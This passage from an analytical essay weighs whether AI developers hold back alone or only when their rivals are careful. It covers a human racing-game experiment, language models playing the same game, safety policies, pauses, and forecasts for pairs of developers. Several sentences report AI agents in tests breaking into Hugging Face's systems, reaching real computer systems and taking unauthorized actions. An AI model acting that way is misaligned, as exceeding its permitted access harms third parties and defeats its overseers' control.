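The rules give players a strong reason to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round game, which is the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version, so both do far better by staying safe when the risk is high. But if one player always chooses Safe regardless of what the other does, the other can win the whole prize with a single unsafe choice. Even in the 90% version, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback and has an expected payoff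 of 99 points. Most players are therefore closer to the less careful developer in the simple game than to the careful one.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made by 338 players in 172 pairs from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% versions. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two riskier versions and found no difference. They also found that players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe choices as they had expected.

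They then ran an exploratory search for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last move. In the fullest analysis, when the two companies were about level, a player who had just chosen Safe had roughly 80% higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In a separate analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimate was about half as large on the log-odds scale (0.28 against 0.61) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

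The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player was behind went with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. Gaining one step takes two more unsafe choices than the opponent makes. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the player's first-round choice. The pattern reversed after a player's own unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind drives unsafe choices, mainly where both sides have been holding back, which is also where a pair of careful developers would have the most to lose.

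Players knew nothing about what kind of person they faced, so the experiment cannot separate the monadic claim from the dyadic one. The closest measure of character is a player's first choice, made before the opponent had done anything. In the fullest analysis, players who began with Unsafe had about 24% higher odds of choosing it later. That relationship was only marginally significant, and it was weaker than the one between a player's choice and the opponent's last move. On this evidence, people's conduct depends more on the other side's behavior than on a fixed disposition.

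A player that simply copies its opponent can appear to prefer careful rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which some players start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. Two such players stay safe throughout. Against someone who always chooses Unsafe, the copier is unsafe from the second round on. A researcher would see restraint in one pair and none in the other, although the copier follows the same rule in both and responds only to the opponent's last move. If one copier starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they take turns being unsafe until the game ends. Starting with Safe and then copying did best when the maximum risk was 90%, while always choosing Unsafe was among the best strategies when it was 10%.

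The setback in this experiment hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by one developer could hurt all of them. People might respond differently to a shared danger.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Each model played against copies of itself and received no information about the opponent beyond the public state of the race. The main comparison used 60 records of play from each of seven models and 340 from the human experiment.

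Over the first five rounds, the human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models from Google. These are choices in a game, and they provide no evidence about how careful the companies that built the models are.

The models also responded to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, 43% for Claude Opus 5, and only 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap in the race mattered most. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because it chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.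 Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so the opponent's moves predicted its own even if they didn't affect its choices.

Two careful companies could also seem to be responding to each other when they are not. If both slow down because the same new evidence of danger alarms them, their conduct will match round after round.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, which produced 6,120 decisions by two of the OpenAI models.

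| Players in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew, so the experiment does not reproduce Gan's main result that laboratories race harder when there are more of them. But the test is weak, because it included only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-player version, so the results cannot show whether a pair is easier to restrain than a larger group.

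The larger races give mixed evidence about whether falling behind leads to more unsafe choices. When the instructions didn't describe its character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time in the lead and 33% in last place. When they described the company's executive as strongly inclined to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. One likely reason is that unsafe choices move a player ahead, so the players most inclined to make them end up in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position unless the instructions gave it a character.

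Those instructions had a much larger effect than position did. Across the models Pham and colleagues tested this way, moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An experimenter can therefore make a language model careful or careless much more easily than they can make a person so. But the models played only copies of themselves, so the main comparison contained no mixed pairs.

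It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers gave it the arithmetic for each option, although the rules stayed the same. This audit did not cover the seven models in the main comparison, which may well have done better.

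## What have AI developers done alone, in pairs and as a group?

A delay that a developer could have avoided is better evidence of restraint than a promise, because the developer gives up nothing by promising restraint until it has a new model ready and a rival close behind. As of early December 2026, frontier developers had made many promises and few sacrifices, and Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of those sacrifices on public record.

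### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. As late as 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* summarized the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

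Anthropic's promise was monadic in form, because it did not mention what kind of rivals Anthropic had. It was weaker in substance, given the warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if others did not match them. Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said this was partly because it is hard to know when a model has crossed a danger level. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and doubted that a company could meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that stopping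 the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

A company with no competitors would have the same trouble with state hackers, so that reason has nothing to do with racing. But the main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that a lone pause would let the least careful rivals set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise because of what rivals might do in the future.

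Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months. In May 2025 the company introduced ASL-3, the strictest safeguards it had defined in detail, and it reports that the cost was reasonable. The hardest case for the promise, and the best test of the monadic claim, would have been a time when safeguards were not ready and a careless rival was close. Anthropic changed the policy before it faced that situation.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contains some monadic commitments, which are plans the company expects to carry out whatever other companies do. They include maintaining the ASL-3 protections and keeping central logs of its AI development to search for signs of sabotage. These plans cover safeguards, but none of them requires Anthropic to wait if the safeguards are late.

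### What Anthropic did alone

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same sort of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and report incidents. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The first of them had begun work by late November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

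Evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, but they can show others how fast it is moving. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This suggests that outsiders can publish uncomfortable facts about the company, in this case that it was speeding up in the year it called for a slower pace.

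From April 2026, the company also transferred about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that in November the company moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend.

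Anthropic's most direct act of restraint was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, saying that no incident had prompted it and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable.

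These steps are the best evidence for monadic restraint in the developers' record, because Anthropic attached no condition about rivals to any of them. Its written policy did not require the steps, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current. Its leaders could therefore end the delay without breaking a formal rule.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up in its announced six-week pause in pretraining. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An evaluator inside the company could settle the question by comparing the new training date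 with the one in earlier plans.

### How much the delay slows AI down

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. However, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

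The six-week and three-day figures differ because Anthropic continues other research during the delay. But if that research recovers nearly all the lost time, Anthropic gives up less of its lead than Amodei implies. Both men can be right only if the next commercial model arrives several weeks late while progress inside the company barely slows.

The waiting period has a larger estimated effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days.

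| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks for the full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 months for the full automation of AI research (Lifland) |

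These estimates all depend on one model, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm them. They also assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted its 14-day version only as an experiment. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting achieves little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer tiny. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes that Anthropic trains six more generations of models once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

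None of this disproves the monadic claim, but the strongest example of monadic restraint may have slowed the frontier by less than a week.

### OpenAI's promise to a careful rival

OpenAI made the most clearly dyadic promise. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

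Under this promise, OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that was close enough and put its own people to work on that rival's project, but it would do nothing for a careless rival, however far ahead. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and a company that is losing has a strong incentive to find fault with the winner's values.

OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it published in April 2026, although the charter stayed online. That does not amount to withdrawing the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it now. OpenAI has also kept competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded and many people would call safety-conscious. Either OpenAI does not think the conditions have been met, or the promise has little influence on what it does.

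### Joint tests and parallel pauses

The two companies have cooperated on a smaller scale. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and in August they published the results. It is unusual in any industry for a company to give its main competitor such a chance to publicise its faults. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts.

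A developer can choose which rival to run joint tests with, but tests between one pair of companies don't show whether either would treat another rival differently. They would support the dyadic claim, that restraint depends on who the rival is, if either company had refused the same exchange with a careless rival. There is no public sign that either had the chance to refuse one.

In August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for two weeks. It did so after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after its own models reached real computer systems during tests. On 2 September, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic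 follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

Anthropic and OpenAI each seem to have paused training mainly in reaction to their own failures, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. Anthropic had reported three incidents on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed its pause on 18 August. Anthropic disclosed its own on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but most of the paused training had resumed by then, so a pause of several weeks had probably begun before OpenAI's announcement.

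Anthropic had earlier argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, so in this case it did more than it had said was necessary. Still, Mills and Sabin observe that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

Before the pauses, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses, but Anthropic said it paused to install live monitoring and strengthen the enclosed systems in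 which it tests models.

### Commitments that depend on every rival

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix about competitors that describes what the company will do in particular competitive situations. The earlier discussion of field-wide restraint covered only one of these situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
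| All competitors with such a model, or about to have one, show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

When Anthropic is in the lead, its commitment depends on how far behind its rivals are, regardless of their character. The commitment therefore restrains Anthropic when waiting would least harm its competitive position. If Anthropic had a four-month lead and needed six months to make its safety case, the commitment would lapse at around the fourth month, when the lead ran out.

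The commitment about better safeguards is the only one that a single rival can trigger. That alone does not make it dyadic, because it would apply equally if a generally careless company had one excellent safeguard, and it does not require Anthropic to wait.

The table has no row for a close race in which some rivals are careful and others are not. Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but does not commit to doing so. It does require itself to publish a comparison with its rivals if industry-wide risk is high and it justifies going ahead partly by the danger those rivals already create. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

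A purely dyadic policy would reward a careful rival even when others were careless, and the appendix contains no such policy. The commitment about all competitors becomes dyadic only when Anthropic has exactly one relevant rival. That could happen, because "highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the standard as met if AI progress roughly doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks set to accelerate further. METR's estimate of a doubling comes close to meeting this second condition, but it covers only well-specified tasks and compares a single year.

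Other developers' policies treat rivals differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

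A developer could commit to hold back only if all its rivals are careful, or to hold back unless one of them is careless. These commitments differ only when it is unclear whether some rivals are careful. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and for each there is a 70% chance of strong evidence that it is careful, a 10% chance of strong evidence that it is careless, and a 20% chance that nobody can tell. If the cases are independent, the first commitment, which needs strong evidence that all five are careful, applies with a probability of about 17%. The second, which lapses only on strong evidence that a rival is careless, applies with a probability of about 59%. Anthropic's wording is closer to the first kind and OpenAI's to the second, though Anthropic's can require a delay and OpenAI's covers the strength of safeguards.

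Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a similar condition in a June 2026 Anthropic report, under which the company would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark helped write the report, which appeared three days after the company filed to go public. Tech Trenches does not think Clark is cynical, but sees competition repeatedly getting in the way of the same honest concern.

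### Nine hours in September

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps that could overlap. First, Anthropic would immediately accept embedded evaluators and ask governments to require other companies to do the same. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. None of the steps involves a bargain between two companies.

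Competition from China limits what the middle step can achieve. Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers would pull ahead. He later put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Yet he had said the risk would fall greatly if pacing provided "even an extra year or two", so full agreement among the American companies would provide only the lower end of that range. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement.

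Three rivals endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. Berkowitz gives the times, in US Eastern Time:

| Time | Statement |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes the essay |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, writes that "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman agrees on the need to "pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls the direction correct but says the details need work |

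Altman also called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Of these statements of support, only the promise about evaluators committed a rival to anything specific.

### One shock, several developers

Four competitors agreed in nine hours, which could be a sign of trust between careful developers or the result of a common shock. A common shock is an event that affects many actors at once, and an observer can mistake its effects for the influence of one actor on another.

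AI developers had faced plenty of shocks. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about the technology. The midterm elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and members of Congress were pleading to stay in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. A company could see the advantage of speaking up before legislators acted, even if it trusted none of its rivals.

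Musk's reply also fits a shock better than a norm among careful companies, because he was the first to respond despite having pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Some invented numbers show how much one such reply can matter. If a shock gives each of three rivals, careful or not, a 60% chance of endorsing the essay that day, the chance that all three do is about 22%. If a norm instead gives careful rivals an 80% chance and careless ones 10%, and two of the three are careful, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 6%. Three endorsements would then favour the shock by more than three to one. If all three rivals were careful, the norm would predict the endorsements better, at 51%.

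Altman's most expensive announcement, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, supports the same conclusion. The news came out on the same Saturday, but Altman had given the interview on the Friday, before Amodei published his essay, so he could not have been responding to it.

A developer's character also changes too slowly to explain the timing. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and complained that safety was making little progress in Washington. By September the same company, under the same chief executive, was asking everyone to slow down. The technology looked more dangerous and the politics had changed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such changes would be enough to move two firms from racing to pacing, even if their values stayed the same.

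The essay had some independent influence. All three rivals referred to it, and they probably would not have spoken on the same day without it. The shock also did not reach everyone. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind in China, where developers faced neither the US Congress nor the same incidents in their own laboratories. Most likely, shared events made the four leaders willing to endorse a slower pace, and Amodei's essay gave the others an occasion to say so. If that is right, the events of 12 September are weak evidence for a norm between pairs of developers.

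### Shared rules and shared limits

On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments agreed with President Trump. Amodei notes that it recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. On 3 December Reuters reported the accord's first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

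The deadlines cover oversight and set no limit on the speed of development, and as of early December they had not yet passed. They also apply equally to companies with very different safety records. A company that meets them may be doing so because the president is watching, in which case an observer would learn little about its attitude to any rival. But auditors could later give two companies a way to check on each other, which a bargain between them would need.

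On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to the news site The Next Web, they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limit. The proposal is for restraint by the whole field, and would hold OpenAI back only once others had agreed.

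Anthropic replied on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, another of its founders, published the company's own figures on that measure and offered to work on it with one rival, OpenAI. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A flawed measure would be a serious problem for two companies trying to coordinate their pace, because one could look level with the other while secretly pulling ahead. The offer is the most promising recent sign of cooperation between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is only an offer to discuss how to measure speed, and it came after each company had decided for itself how fast to go.

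### Self-interest and the replies to it

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic on the night of 12 September to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". (Regulatory capture here means shaping the rules so that they protect established companies.)

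Anthropic has since met part of that challenge. No law required the delay it announced, and the announcement came 27 days after the elections, too late to serve as a campaign stunt. OpenAI's answer is weaker because it had already paused training and put off its public offering when Sacks wrote, and its November proposal depends on other companies.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to judge from conduct, but Amodei's proposals for legislation fit it poorly. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes him, strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic's scaling policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Still, an established company might find strict rules easier to comply with than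 a newcomer would, so regulatory capture remains a possible motive.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf adds that bank supervisors are effective because a government can punish the bank. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Eleven days later it announced that it was delaying the release of its next AI model, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports the rise alongside mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally.

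One day's share price cannot show that investors were rewarding caution. If they were, Anthropic now gives up less by holding back alone, and the simple game described earlier predicts that a developer in that position will restrain itself whoever its rivals are. Its conduct would look monadic for as long as the money and the investors' approval lasted. Restraint motivated by self-interest would still count as restraint, though it would be less admirable and perhaps less durable.

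Amodei argues that market forces can reward careful behaviour, and calls the result a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. Anthropic makes a similar claim for its scaling policy, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If this is right, one company's restraint can make careless rivals more careful. Both the monadic and the dyadic claim leave out this effect because they take each developer's character as given.

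Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, and so encourages others to race. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, since being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with a rough calculation. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone doubles the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. Asking everyone to slow down while carrying on in the meantime then need not be hypocritical. But every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same calculation. Two companies could each estimate 80% for itself and 60% for the other, and both would keep going even if each sincerely wanted both to stop.

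## Which pairs of developers would each claim expect to hold, and which to defect?

To forecast how a pair of developers will behave, an observer first has to decide whether each one is careful. Political scientists can look up a state's democracy score, but there is no accepted equivalent for AI companies. Published safety frameworks, outside evaluation, internal governance and independent scores could each serve as a measure of carefulness.

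### What could play the part of democracy

A published framework is the easiest to check. GovAI counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic in adopting one by early 2026. But companies write these frameworks themselves and mostly report on their own compliance, so having one is an easy standard to meet. SpaceXAI meets it, although expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, called its framework's danger thresholds "effectively non-binding".

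Outside evaluation relies less on a company's word. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports testing the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend before a model reliably helped with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A developer could do well on this test and still cut its own testing short to beat a rival.

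A developer's internal governance is the closest equivalent to the democratic institutions that slow a leader down. The Institute's reviewers found few bodies with the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. Anthropic has the best governance grade, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Anthropic's restraint may therefore depend on those seven people as much as on its rules.

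An independent score combines all of this evidence. For the summer index, the Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, from F (worth 0) to A+ (4.3), and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

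| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |

The best overall grade is a C+, and the Institute considers even the leaders far from adequate. A "careful" developer is therefore careful only by the standards of its industry. If a stricter observer judged none of the six to be careful, the monadic and dyadic claims would imply identical forecasts.

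### How a classification can go wrong

If a score already penalizes developers for racing, using it to predict racing is circular. The Institute's reviewers did penalize such conduct. They criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, and several described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself. These remarks mostly concern two domains, safety frameworks and existential safety. In the other four domains, the letter grades still average more than 2.1 for each of the top three developers and less than 1.2 for each of the other three. The evidence for the grades also ends before the training pauses of August and the statements of September, so the grades don't reflect either.

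The grades can also fail to reflect a loss of restraint. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose to B−, from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The reviewers may have given more credit for a detailed document than they took away for the lost promise, whereas someone trying to predict restraint would give the lost promise more weight.

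Cut-offs cause as much trouble here as they do with democracy scores. The summer index lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3, so the grade depends on whether scores are rounded down or to the nearest grade. The Institute probably intended to round down, because rounding to the nearest grade would turn Anthropic's C+ into a B−. If developers needed at least a C+ to count as careful, whether OpenAI qualified would depend on which of its two grades was used.

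A cut-off of 2.0 would be no more reliable, because Google DeepMind scores only 0.01 above it. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, but suppose that four reviewers graded each domain. If one of them lowered one of Google DeepMind's grades by a full letter, the company's overall score would fall by about 0.04, and it would no longer count as careful.

In studying states, Altman and colleagues avoid cut-offs by using a pair's average score and the gap between its members' scores. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have an average of 2.34 and a gap of 0.65, while Google DeepMind and Meta have an average of 1.67 and a gap of 0.69. A cut-off between Google DeepMind and Meta would class the first pair as careful and the second as mixed, although their gaps are almost the same. Altman and colleagues' method would predict somewhat more racing in the second pair because its average is lower,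 but estimating the size of the difference would require far more than fifteen pairs.

Another difficulty with the dyadic claim is that a developer acts on its own opinion of a rival, which may differ from the Institute's. Rivals hire each other's staff and hear things that outsiders do not. A company that trusted FAR.AI's test more than the Institute's grades would put Google in the same group as SpaceXAI. Recognition also has to be mutual. If each of two careful developers has an independent 80% chance of seeing that the other is careful, both will see it only 64% of the time. In the remaining 36%, the pair could race even if the dyadic claim were correct.

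### Six developers under one rule

In the forecasts below, a developer counts as careful if its overall score in the summer 2026 index is at least 1.7, the value of a C−. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are careful under this rule, and Meta, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek are not. The widest gap among the six scores is between Google DeepMind and Meta, and any cut-off in that gap would give the same two groups. The six developers form three careful pairs, nine mixed pairs and three pairs with no careful member.

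The table gives forecasts for 2027, made in December 2026. They assume that the classification is right and does not change, and that nothing else affects racing. A developer trains at the same pace whoever its rivals are, so each row describes what two developers would do if each were the other's most important rival.

| Pair | Average score | Gap | Monadic claim | Dyadic claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
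| Anthropic–OpenAI | 2.47 | 0.38 | Both hold back | Both hold back |
| Anthropic–Google DeepMind | 2.34 | 0.65 | Both hold back | Both hold back |
| OpenAI–Google DeepMind | 2.15 | 0.27 | Both hold back | Both hold back |
| Anthropic–Meta | 1.99 | 1.34 | Only Anthropic holds back | Both race |
| Anthropic–SpaceXAI | 1.66 | 2.01 | Only Anthropic holds back | Both race |
| Anthropic–DeepSeek | 1.57 | 2.19 | Only Anthropic holds back | Both race |
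| OpenAI–Meta | 1.80 | 0.96 | Only OpenAI holds back | Both race |
| OpenAI–SpaceXAI | 1.47 | 1.63 | Only OpenAI holds back | Both race |
| OpenAI–DeepSeek | 1.38 | 1.81 | Only OpenAI holds back | Both race |
| Google DeepMind–Meta | 1.67 | 0.69 | Only Google DeepMind holds back | Both race |
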